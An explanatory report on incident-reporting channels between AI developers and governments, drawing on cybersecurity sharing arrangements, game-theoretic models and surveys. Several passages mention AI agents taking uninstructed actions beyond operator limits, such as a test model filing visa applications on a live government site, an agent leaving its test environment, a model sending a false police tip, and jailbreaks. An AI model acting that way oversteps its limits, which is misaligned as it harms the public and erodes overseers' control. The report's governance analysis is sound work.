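# Standing Incident Channels Between AI Developers and Governments

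## What a standing incident channel is and what AI developers would report

A standing incident channel is an agreed route, with named contacts and rules, by which AI developers and governments share information about serious incidents before and during emergencies. A developer can use it to tell a government that someone has misused or stolen one of its models, or that a model can do something dangerous, and the government can send warnings back. The United States began building one in October 2026. Most evidence on what makes such a channel work comes from cybersecurity, where companies and governments have exchanged warnings about attacks since the late 1980s.

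A developer might find late on a Friday that a server holding an unreleased model has sent out far more data than it should have. Someone may have copied the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The logs have gaps, and it will take days to find out whether the copying finished. That evening the company has to decide whom in government to call, what it may tell them, and what it risks by telling them.

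A developer could reasonably call any of several US offices. The FBI investigates theft, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps companies deal with intrusions. The National Security Agency (NSA) has a Super Intelligence Security Center, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The Commerce Department has CAISI, the center that tests frontier models, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff may already know the model, but it is doubtful that they could take a call at night. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the center as tiny and without a permanent leader, and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that its officials now report informally to a White House office. The White House also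 has a task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in autumn 2026. One of its leaders, the Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The 120-day clock started when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*, so its plans may not be settled before mid-February 2027.

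What the company may report depends on contracts and law. The logs hold customers' data, the firm that runs the servers has its own confidentiality terms, and the lawyers will want to know whether a report to one agency can reach another. Staying silent also carries risks. The task force's leaders said in October that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", though *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) noted that the statement did not make clear what penalties or enforcement would follow. Emil Michael has also vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

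Reporting an incident is risky too. A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. The task force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

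### The parts of a channel

A standing channel is meant to settle these questions in advance. It needs named contacts and deputies on both sides who can recognise each other and have a secure way to send files. These arrangements are easy to get wrong. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other large developers. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that under a vague mandate, information can fail to reach the people who need it because nobody has the job of receiving it or acting on it.

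The channel also needs triggers, the written rules on which events call for a report. For example, they specify whether developers should report a suspected copy of the weights or only a confirmed one. The Forum argues that if triggers are too broad, serious reports get lost among trivial ones, and if they are vague, each company interprets them differently. Legislators have already faced this problem. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that European law required a report of a recent incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, but that future incidents may fall outside it.

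A reporting deadline needs a defined starting point. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the time between Anthropic noticing and the police hearing, which was the smallest part of the delay. A deadline can also be too tight, and the Forum warns against any that assumes the company has already found the root cause. One solution is to ask for a brief first notice and accept the analysis later. The EU's NIS2 directive on network security does this, requiring an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

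The channel also needs rules on who may see a report. Cybersecurity already uses the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), whose labels range from red, for the individual recipients only, to clear, for anyone. The label governs how recipients may share a report, but it does not stop a court from demanding it. The reporter needs legal protection for that, often a safe harbor, which is a legal promise that nobody will use the report, or the act of reporting, against the reporter in stated ways.

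A standing channel also includes feedback and rehearsal, which are easy to leave out. Feedback means the government tells the reporter what it did with the report and whether other companies have seen the same thing. A company that never hears back has put work into reporting and learned nothing. For rehearsal, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA, recommends drills that cover reporting as well as detection and recovery. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes an early drill that CISA ran with companies in 2024, a four-hour tabletop exercise simulating a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. Such an exercise can show whether people know whom to call, but probably reveals little about whether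 anyone would answer at eleven at night.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably, and much of the Forum's brief is devoted to distinguishing them. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and others. It runs in every direction and needs no triggering event. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has happened, and it generally runs one way, from company to government, under a law or an agreement. Incident response is containing the incident and recovering from it, and is done mostly by the developer's own technical, legal and security staff. In the Friday evening example, cutting the server off from the network is response, calling Washington is reporting, and telling the company's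 rivals the following week how the intruder got in would be sharing.

The distinction matters because a rule that helps one of these activities can damage another. Sharing depends on trust, and the Forum expects companies to withhold information if what they say in a sharing forum can trigger a duty to report. A duty to report does not give the receiving agency staff who can act on the reports. A standing channel has to handle all of these communications through the same few contacts, so the parties need to know which rules apply to each message.

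Whether formal reporting should cover near-misses is contentious. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. The Forum thinks voluntary sharing generally suits such events better than formal reporting. According to Hoefer, GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends extending reporting regimes to near-misses. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in keeping the triggers narrow, though its concern about the volume of reports is fair. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers near-misses but is entirely voluntary, so it leaves the question open for now.

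The Frontier Model Forum does not offer a route for reports to government. Its six member companies have had a sharing agreement among themselves since March 2025, but in May 2026 the Forum was still only exploring exchanges with governments. In its slides for a NIST workshop that month, it said it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

For that workshop, on 14 May, NIST invited developers, incident responders, academics and operators of critical infrastructure to look for gaps in existing guidance. In the opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed sorting incidents by the AI's role. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", somebody attacks the AI system, for example by stealing the model or poisoning its training data. In an "AI-induced incident", the AI causes harm because a person misuses it or it malfunctions. NIST planned to update its existing cybersecurity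 practices to cover attacks on AI and to write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction. Almost six months later, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report on the event, which had more than 400 participants. It still listed information sharing and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work.

### What developers would report

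In a misuse report, a developer tells a government that someone has used its model for a crime, an attack or an influence campaign. One example in NIST's slides is a state that runs many accounts with one provider to mount cyber operations. The developer can see the accounts, the prompts and the payment details. It usually cannot see the victims or be sure who is behind the accounts, but a government may know both. Account names and internet addresses probably lose most of their usefulness within days, once the attacker notices the ban and replaces them, while a description of the method may stay useful for months. The report embarrasses the developer, whose safeguards failed. A mistaken report can also harm an innocent user by exposing their conversations to the police.

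Model theft means stealing a model's weights, or secrets that would allow someone to rebuild the model. The developer and its cloud provider hold the technical evidence, though an intelligence service may learn of the theft first by watching the thief. The first hours matter most, because someone may be able to stop the copy while it is still being transferred or is on a rented server that investigators can trace. After that, nobody can recall it, and the government can use the report mainly to understand what an adversary can now do. This report is likely to hurt the developer more with customers and investors than any other, and if it leaks early, other intruders can learn where the vulnerability is.

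Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a borderline case of theft. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six China-based firms had used it on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation doesn't require breaking into a server, and to a developer it looks like heavy use by customers. Each developer sees only the activity on its own models, so an agency that combines reports from several developers can know more than any of them. Distillation is also awkward to classify. Raunak and Cihon put model theft under attacks on AI, but they list distillation under misuse when the purpose is to make a copy without the original's refusals.

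A capability discovery is a developer's finding that a model can do something dangerous, before anyone has used it for harm. At first the developer is often the only party that knows. The information stays useful longer than an attacker's address does, perhaps for months, until the developer releases the model or a competitor reaches the same point, and in that time a government can prepare defences. Reporting is less embarrassing because nobody has done anything wrong, but it may delay a launch or invite restrictions, and it reveals how far the company's research has got. The report can itself be hazardous if it explains how to obtain the dangerous result. It fits neither of NIST's working definitions, because nobody has attacked the system and no harm has occurred, so triggers written only for incidents would not cover it. Under the Forum's scheme, the developer would share it voluntarily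 by briefing an agency.

A fourth kind of report covers models' own actions. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. An event does not count as primarily a control incident if an outsider planted the instructions. The definition includes events that no cybersecurity rule would cover, such as the 20 incomplete visa applications that an Anthropic test model filed on a live State Department website in 2026 without hacking anything. The developer has the agent's logs, but the person affected may be the first to notice, so the agencies also ask developers to set up a way for outsiders to report incidents. Speed matters while the agent is still running. After that, the report is useful for its lessons, which remain relevant.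 These reports are also considerably embarrassing for the developer, because it has no attacker to blame.

### ISACs, CERTs and CISA

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a member organisation, usually run by an industry, that collects and passes on threat information. American industries began setting them up after a 1998 presidential directive encouraged them to, and there are now more than twenty, serving banks, electricity companies, hospitals and others. Members typically pay dues. They send in threat indicators (technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address or a file fingerprint) and accounts of what they have seen. The center's analysts can pass these on without naming the sender. ISACs also pass on government advice. In September 2026, for example, WaterISAC's *NSA Releases Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene to Counter AI-Enhanced Targeting*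 (2026) summarised a week-old NSA guide for water utilities, with the urgent steps, such as patching and making an inventory of the network, at the top.

A computer emergency response team (CERT, or CSIRT) receives reports of security incidents and coordinates the response. Carnegie Mellon University opened the first in 1988, with Pentagon funding, after the Morris worm disabled a good part of the early internet. Many governments now run a national team, and large companies have their own. A CERT serves a constituency, which may be a company or a whole country, rather than members as an ISAC does, and a national team will generally take a report from anyone. Some CERTs also handle newly found software flaws. The finder tells the team in confidence, the team tells the vendor, and they delay publication until there is a fix or a deadline passes.

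CISA is the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, which Congress established within the Department of Homeland Security in 2018. Companies can join its programmes but not the agency itself. It takes in incident reports, publishes alerts, and runs Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service for exchanging machine-readable threat data. It also leads the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a team from government and industry that, as CISA describes it, gathers, analyses and shares cyber risk information. NIST's working definition of an attack on AI comes from the collaborative's playbook. Companies send CISA much of what they report voluntarily, and in 2015 Congress passed a law to shield those that share certain threat data.

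### How far the comparison with cybersecurity goes

Cybersecurity is a closer match for AI incident reporting than aviation or nuclear energy, which the Forum's brief looks to for lessons, although both have long experience with reports of accidents and near-misses. In cybersecurity, adversaries adapt to what defenders know, and victims can often keep an incident quiet. Much of the benefit of a report also goes to others, although the reporting company bears the burden. Cybersecurity reporting arrangements have run for decades, and economists, auditors and the responders themselves have examined them, so there is more to study. Some AI incidents, especially model theft, are already cybersecurity incidents.

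Still, the comparison is weak in several ways. An ISAC with thousands of members can hide the source of a report among them. The Forum's agreement covered six companies, and in a group that small a few technical details will identify the reporter. Those companies are also close rivals that sell similar products to the same customers, whereas two regional water utilities have little to fear from each other. AI also lacks the official standing of the industries around which many ISACs formed. In August 2026 a report was still calling on the United States to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as lead agency, according to Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

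The material shared also differs. A threat indicator is a short string that a machine can check against network traffic, and companies exchange them in enormous numbers. A report that an AI agent left its test environment is several pages long, and someone with the right background has to read it. A developer may have only a handful to send in a year. The number of indicators shared and the speed of sharing are therefore weak evidence of whether an AI channel would work. Evidence about trust, legal exposure and the lack of feedback should apply better, because it concerns why companies share information at all.

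The hardest findings to handle are those that would be dangerous if they leaked. A malicious internet address would do little damage, but a working account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could do a great deal. The nearest precedent is how a CERT handles unpatched software flaws, which are also dangerous to disclose. A CERT usually has to keep a flaw secret only until the vendor issues a fix. An AI developer can restrict its own model, but it cannot remove the same ability from a competitor's model or from one whose weights are already public.

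## Economic models of why companies share or withhold

In the early 2000s, economists began to model why a company would pay for a report that mostly benefits others. They mostly used game theory, in which each company does what suits it best given what it expects the others to do. They looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company would gain by changing only its own. The main models predate frontier AI, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that incentives in AI safety can be structured like those in information security, and the older models are useful for understanding what sharing depends on.

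### Free riding

Free riding means benefiting from others' reports while withholding one's own. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) analyses it using a model of two firms. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and what share of the resulting knowledge to pass to the other. A firm's own spending lowers its chance of a breach, and so does the other firm's spending, but only to the extent that the other firm shares. Each firm tries to minimise the sum of its security spending and its expected loss from a breach.

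If somebody can force the firms to share, both end up better off and spend less on security, because the partner's knowledge replaces some of their own work. Breaches, however, become less likely in one of the paper's examples and more likely in another, depending on how easily shared knowledge substitutes for a firm's own effort. The firms also cut their spending too far, because neither counts the protection that its spending gives the other. In one numerical example, firms that would spend 10 and 8 on their own spend about 7 and 6 when they have to share, a total of about 13, when the best total for the pair would be nearly 15.

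Gordon and colleagues conclude that if two firms can each choose how much to share, neither shares anything, even though sharing in their model takes no staff time and carries no legal risk. A firm that shares more knowledge allows its partner to cut its own security budget, and the partner then has less knowledge to send back. The result therefore depends on shared knowledge replacing the recipient's own work. That may be less true of AI incidents, since news that an agent had escaped a test environment might well lead other developers to spend more on containment.

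Gordon and colleagues also assume that neither firm profits from the other's breach, and they point out that a firm that did would have a further reason to keep quiet. The little evidence they had was consistent with their pessimism. In a 2002 magazine survey, about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. But the survey could not show that free riding was the reason.

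One proposed remedy is for the sharing organisation to charge each member for the losses that other members actually suffer, and to pay each member a fixed subsidy equal to the losses it would expect if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. If all members do this, the charges and subsidies cancel out on average, but a member that withholds a useful warning pays for the damage. The organisation would have to verify every loss and know how each firm's spending affects everyone's risk, which is unlikely to be possible in any AI channel.

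### Sharing between competitors

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by including customers. In their model, two rivals selling similar products choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, then set prices. A firm that shares risks losing customers if news of a breach leaks. The paper mentions a security company that cut its ties with CERT in 2003, complaining that CERT had passed the company's reports of software flaws to third parties. But customers have more confidence in a firm when they know that its competitor is sharing security information with it.

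In this model, both firms share some information but never all of it, and each shares more when the other does. Larger firms share more, as do firms in closer competition. When a firm shares, its rival's product becomes more attractive and the rival can raise its price, so the firm that shared is under less pressure to cut its own. This benefit is greater when price competition is stronger. Both firms also share more if one commits before the other joins than if they choose at the same time.

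These results depend on sharing raising demand. If a firm's sharing lowered demand for its rival's product, two similar firms would share nothing. Sharing is also less attractive if the information reduces the rival's cost of serving each additional customer, because the rival can then undercut the firm that helped it. Even when sharing raises demand, the firms share less than would be best for them jointly, and the best level is higher still once customers' interests are counted. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore want governments to encourage firms to coordinate their sharing, as long as the firms do not use this coordination to fix prices.

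Frontier AI developers resemble the firms in the hopeful case because they are large and compete closely. But customers can see that a developer belongs to a channel far more easily than they can see how much it reports, so the effect on demand would reward joining more than candour. Gal-Or and Ghose avoid this difficulty by assuming that any information a firm shares is truthful.

### Repeated sharing

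Members of a channel deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward candour. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, modelled any number of firms that each decide, in every period, whether to disclose fully or conceal something. In the current period, a firm always does better by concealing, whatever the others do, yet every firm would be better off if all of them disclosed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the firms play it only once, none of them discloses fully.

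If firms repeatedly face the choice to share or withhold, each can base its future cooperation on how the others have behaved, provided it has some sign of who has been honest. Naghizadeh and Liu introduce a monitor, which could be a government or a research group, that judges each firm and publishes its verdict. The monitor makes mistakes, but it catches a concealing firm more than half the time and accuses an honest firm less than half the time. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that firms that care enough about the future can still get close to full disclosure. In their two-firm example, a verdict against one firm leads to a worse deal for it later and a better one for the other. These punishments can be milder when the monitor is more accurate, though honest firms still suffer some of them by mistake.

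Three or more firms can also manage without a monitor. After each period, they tell one another whom they suspect. Under the rules, a firm's accusations don't affect its own payoff, so it gains nothing by lying.

This proves that cooperation is possible, but permanent silence is also an equilibrium. Naghizadeh and Liu do not calculate how patient firms must be to cooperate, and they assume that monitoring is free. They also hold security spending fixed, so firms cannot change their spending in response to sharing, which is what caused the problem in Gordon and colleagues' model.

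### A worked example

This example was made for this report, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Five developers belong to a channel, and each has one incident per period. A developer that reports its incident loses c = 2 in staff time, embarrassment and legal risk, and each of the other four gains 1. If everyone reports, each member gains B = 4 per period from the others' reports and loses c = 2 on its own, for a net gain of B − c = 2.

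A member that withholds its report keeps the full 4 in that period. The others catch it with chance q, and if they do, they expel it for good and it receives nothing more. Members give the next period a weight of d = 0.8 compared with the present one, the period after that 0.8 × 0.8, and so on. Future membership is therefore worth d × (B − c) / (1 − d), which comes to 0.8 × 2 / 0.2 = 8. Withholding saves c now and puts that future value at risk with chance q, so reporting pays when

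q × d × (B − c) / (1 − d) ≥ c

With these numbers, 8q must be at least 2, so q must be at least 0.25. This means the group must catch at least one in four concealed incidents. The table gives the same calculation for other values of B and c.

| Situation | B | c | Lowest q at which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' reports only | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Government warnings worth 4, reserved for members | 8 | 2 | 0.083 |
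| The same warnings, with expected legal loss raising the cost of a report | 8 | 4 | 0.25 |
| The higher legal loss without the warnings | 4 | 4 | No q is enough |

In the last case, a member loses as much by reporting as it gains from the other members' reports, so it would be no worse off without membership.

Greater reciprocity, lower legal exposure and better detection can substitute for one another. A channel that catches few offenders can still work if members get a lot in return or if reporting is legally safe. For a given d, the threshold depends only on the ratio of B to c, so a government that doubles the legal cost of reporting can offset this by doubling what members receive. But once a report costs a member as much as it receives from membership, better detection no longer helps.

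The government's warnings have this effect only because they are reserved for members. If an expelled developer kept receiving them, it would lose only the other members' reports, and the threshold would go back to 0.25. But withholding a serious warning from an expelled developer would also leave that developer's users exposed, so the threat to withhold may not be credible for the warnings that matter most.

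If members are impatient and give the next period a weight of only 0.5, the group has to catch every concealed incident. A developer racing to release its next model might well care that little about what the channel will offer it a year later. Wrongful expulsions also raise the minimum q. If an honest member has a 5% chance of being expelled by mistake each period, q has to be at least 0.35, even before counting the reports lost when the group expels other honest members.

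Detection is the weakest part of this arrangement. Legislators can reduce legal exposure and agencies can decide what to send back, but usually only the developer knows what it found. The chance of being caught withholding a report probably varies a lot with the kind of incident. A stolen model may turn up somewhere, and police may trace a crime back to the model used in it. A capability discovery may leave no trace outside the company unless an employee talks. It is hard to imagine an outside monitor catching withheld discoveries more than half the time, as the monitor in Naghizadeh and Liu's economic model does.

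Journalists could do some of the detection. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) includes commentators in a model of AI regulation and finds that if they can investigate developers correctly, there is little need for hard regulation, and regulators do too little checking of their own. But when commentators lose little by being wrong, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development increases. Relying on the press to detect secret, technically difficult incidents would therefore be risky.

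### Compulsory reporting

Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, found that a legal duty to report depends on detecting companies that withhold reports as much as reciprocal sharing does, even though the duty applies whether or not a company gets anything back. In their model, a regulator decides how often to audit, and two firms decide how much to invest in security and whether to report the breaches they detect. The regulator uses the reports to advise other firms, which makes breaches less likely to spread.

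A firm that reports bears the cost of disclosure for certain. A firm that keeps quiet bears no extra cost unless an audit finds the breach, in which case it bears both the disclosure cost and a penalty. Reporting therefore pays when the chance of an audit is at least

disclosure cost / (disclosure cost + penalty)

In Laube and Böhme's model, when there are no audits, firms report only if disclosure is free, however large the penalty. If the penalty equals the disclosure cost, the regulator has to audit half of all firms to make them report. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so Laube and Böhme estimate that it would need more than 40,000 audits per period. A penalty nine times the disclosure cost would reduce the number to 8,000.

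The regulator can't just keep raising the penalty, because an audit cannot distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. Laube and Böhme assume that firms miss 20% of their breaches, which they call optimistic. Large penalties therefore punish honest firms too, and can push firms to spend more on security than the protection is worth. They conclude that a duty to report makes most sense when breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure costs firms little, firms detect most of their breaches, and the authority turns reports into advice that others can use. They had no empirical evidence for the last condition. In their model, a duty to report is much less worthwhile if the agency does little with the reports.

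A reporting duty also changes how firms spend their security budgets. A second model, in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), predicts that firms will overspend on detecting breaches and underspend on preventing them, although how the regulator enforces the rule can shift spending back towards prevention. For AI, some extra effort on detection might be welcome. Too little detection seems the greater risk if the law covers only incidents a company knows about and nobody audits the company, because a developer can then avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

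Deadlines do not remove these problems. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026), a review of 14 academic sources, found that late reporting remains a systemic problem despite the clear deadlines in EU law. One cause it identifies is a mismatch between what forensic investigations produce and what legal forms require, which none of the economic models includes. Firms may also delay on purpose. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* explains that they might manipulate information about an incident to postpone disclosure, since an early announcement can reveal a weakness they have not yet fixed. A US securities rule, for example, gives companies four business days to disclose an incident after they determine that it is material, so they have some control over when that period begins.

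The theory does not settle whether reporting should be voluntary or compulsory. A voluntary channel can penalise a developer only by withdrawing the channel's benefits, which won't sway one that gets little from membership, but a legal penalty can. In the last row of the table, no chance of detection was high enough to make reporting worthwhile. Under Laube and Böhme's formula, a penalty of 12 would make it worthwhile with an audit chance of 0.25. But compulsion can also make candour riskier, especially if a report can serve as evidence that the company broke another rule, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that it may discourage voluntary sharing. A duty to report without audits is probably the worst combination, because it adds legal risk for companies that report and does little to those that don't.

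### Small groups, unequal members and outsiders

Researchers have not tested these models much. Laube and Böhme's 2017 survey of the field, *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*, found that many theoretical works assume sharing is beneficial and that empirical validation is often missing. Results can also depend on modelling choices. For instance, an earlier model of AI safety investment found that weak regulation could backfire. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* does not find this effect and attributes the earlier result to that model's simplified costs and lack of detail on competition. The thresholds in the worked example come from invented numbers, so they should not be relied on.

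Most of the models have only two firms, and frontier AI has few developers. In a small group, expelling one member also hurts those who remain. If the five developers in the example expel one, each of the other four receives 3 instead of 4, and the lowest workable detection rate, q, rises from 0.25 to 0.5. If they expel another, reporting is no longer worthwhile at all. A group that catches 30% of concealed incidents would therefore stop reporting after its first expulsion. Members who foresee this may prefer to overlook the offence, in which case the threat of expulsion would not deter concealment.

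The developers are also unequal. Suppose one of the five has two incidents per period because it runs more models for more customers. Reporting both would cost it 4 and gain it 4, so it would have no reason to stay, although the others would miss its reports most. A few participants made most of the contributions to CISA's AIS service, and an AI channel could easily come to depend on one or two companies in the same way. In a preliminary analysis of unequal firms, Gal-Or and Ghose find that the firm better able to use shared information may have less incentive to share its own.

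Some reports would help a rival catch up. An account of how a model acquired a dangerous skill may reveal how to train a more capable model. If the sender loses another 1 in advantage this way, c rises to 3 and the lowest workable q rises to 0.75. The developer could protect its lead by sending the sensitive part only to the government. The other members would then learn less and have less reason to keep contributing, unless the government turned the report into a usable warning that didn't reveal the method.

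The models' most serious omission is harm to outsiders. Gordon and colleagues exclude harm to firms outside the sharing group from their measure of social cost, and Gal-Or and Ghose acknowledge that they count only one industry, although a breach at a bank can hurt people in many others. For AI, most of the harm from a serious incident might fall on people who belong to no channel. Suppose each report in the example also prevented harm worth 10 to the public. None of the thresholds would change, because no member counts that 10. With c = 4 and no government warnings, the developers would stay silent even though each report would cost 4 and do 14 worth of good. This is the strongest economic argument for involving a government. It can offer developers warnings and legal protection in return for the public's share of the benefit, or it can require the reports and check that they arrive.

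## Surveys of members and measurements of the data they share

The economic models treat the cost and benefit of a report as known numbers. Researchers have asked members of sharing groups what they get out of sharing and what discourages them. Others have collected the data that companies and groups circulate and checked how new, timely and accurate it is. Members say they value sharing, but much of the data is late or covers little of what attackers do.

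### The Swiss network

The most useful survey, *To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), studied MELANI-net, a closed network run as a partnership between the Swiss government and private industry. Its 424 members were senior managers in charge of cybersecurity at their organisations, and all had passed government background checks. When a member posted a threat on the internal message board, others could comment, and those who wanted the details then met in person, for example over lunch. No law required members to share, and they chose who received their information.

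The survey ran from October to December 2017, and 262 members (62%) responded. It measured the frequency of sharing by how strongly members agreed, on a five-point scale, with statements such as that they frequently shared their security knowledge with MELANI. It measured what the study calls intensity by how often members said they commented on other people's posts.

On average, members scored 4.1 out of 5 for believing that sharing is useful, but 2.7, slightly below neutral, for sharing frequently. Their average for commenting fell between "rarely" (less than 10% of the time) and "occasionally" (about 30%). The table shows which attitudes were associated with more or less sharing after Mermoud and colleagues accounted for age, education, industry and length of membership.

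| Member's attitude or expectation | Sharing own information | Responding to others |
|---|---|---|
| Believes sharing is useful | No clear link | More |
| Expects help from others in return | More | More |
| Expects pay or job security in return | More | No clear link |
| Finds sharing laborious | Less | Less |
| Expects a better reputation | No clear link | No clear link |
| Trusts that colleagues' knowledge is useful | More | No clear link |

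Only expected help and effort were linked to both measures. Effort was linked especially strongly to responding to others. Reputation may have shown no effect because the questions came from research on public forums, where contributors compete for esteem, while MELANI-net's members had no public audience.

Mermoud and colleagues measured trust by asking members whether their colleagues' security knowledge was reliable, effective and useful. They also asked whether colleagues would refrain from taking advantage of what a member shared, but dropped that question because the answers did not fit statistically with the rest. The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether a recipient would leak or exploit a report, which is probably what a frontier AI developer would worry about most.

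Among members who had more trust in their colleagues' knowledge, expecting pay or job security was less strongly linked with sharing, but expecting help in return was linked with it about as strongly as among other members. This fits the economists' view that a channel needs to give something back, although in Switzerland the return that mattered was often just an answer to a question.

These are associations, and in some of them cause and effect could be reversed. A member who shares often may get a lot of help and so learn to expect it. Many respondents skipped questions, so the final calculations use answers from 188 people, or 44% of the membership. People who had already left could not answer, and keen sharers may have been more likely to respond. Nobody compared the answers with the message board to check who had posted.

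Mermoud and colleagues caution against making sharing compulsory, since people might comply by sending irrelevant, late or false information. The concern is reasonable, but their survey could not test it because nobody in the network was required to share.

### Personal contact, vetting and anonymity

Other surveys suggest that people prefer to share with people they know. In 2022 the threat intelligence company Pulsedive asked practitioners how they exchanged information. Direct messages and small groups of trusted peers scored far higher than other methods on participation, perceived quality and results, but they took a lot of manual work and could conflict with confidentiality agreements. In *Sharing, Compared*, the follow-up to that survey, Chi (2024) notes that people often overlook the time and effort this networking takes. People who answer a survey about networking probably do more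 of it than most, so these results may overstate how much the profession relies on personal contacts.

Broader surveys find less enthusiasm. McAfee Labs surveyed 500 security professionals, and only 42% took part in sharing initiatives, according to FedScoop's *Industry eager to receive, hesitant to share cyber threat data*. More than a third were hesitant to share even if they got information in return. Zibak and Simpson (2019), in *Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, list trust, incompatible systems and a lack of incentives among the persistent barriers. Mermoud and colleagues cite organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, that had warned for years that people were reluctant to share even where the technical systems existed. They also cite ENISA's view that numerous rules on labelling, storing and accessing shared information probably slow sharing. This is consistent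 with the Swiss result on effort, and it is a difficulty for an AI channel, which would need strict handling rules for its most dangerous reports.

Vetting and group size are harder to assess. Everyone in the Swiss network, MELANI-net, had passed the same checks, so the survey cannot show whether vetting made them more open. No one has varied the size of a single group, either. MELANI-net shows that several hundred people can share classified and highly sensitive information without anonymity, at least when they can choose whom to meet and few of them are direct competitors.

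Anonymity matters most to a company that fears exposure. For *Sharing Is Caring*, Jesus, Bains and Chang reviewed the literature and analysed about a million shared records from 2014 to 2022. They found that confidentiality is a key barrier to open sharing but may be a weaker one than people presume. However, shared records cannot show what other companies withheld, which probably includes the most embarrassing incidents.

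### How little the feeds overlap

Companies often receive threat indicators in a feed, a regularly updated list that their security systems can read. For *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file fingerprints every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. The feeds included public lists, commercial data and contributions to Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform where hundreds of companies share indicators.

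Li and colleagues sorted the address feeds into six kinds of malicious activity. In four of them, including spam and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), more than 97% of the addresses appeared in only one feed. The feeds overlapped more in the other two, but 73% of the addresses of computers that scan the internet for weaknesses and 88% of those that try to guess passwords still appeared in only one feed.

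Although the feeds overlapped little, even combining them missed most of the scanning addresses that Li and colleagues recorded with a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that tries many of them is probably scanning. In three months the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses. All the scanning feeds combined contained less than 2% of them, and only around 10% of those that had probed more than 10,000 addresses.

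Most of the scanning feeds also had a median delay of one to three days behind the telescope. Twenty-one of the 47 address feeds included addresses of popular websites, among them GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, so a company that automatically blocked every address on its list could have cut off its own staff from those sites. Larger feeds were not reliably faster or more accurate. Many entries were labelled only "malicious" or "suspicious", so recipients had to guess how to respond.

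ThreatExchange did better in one respect, because two of its feeds listed a large share of their entries before the telescope or VirusTotal, a service that checks files and websites with dozens of security scanners, had recorded them. Li and colleagues suggest that Facebook and its partners may face more targeted attacks. The early entries are some evidence that a closed group can find threats that general monitoring misses.

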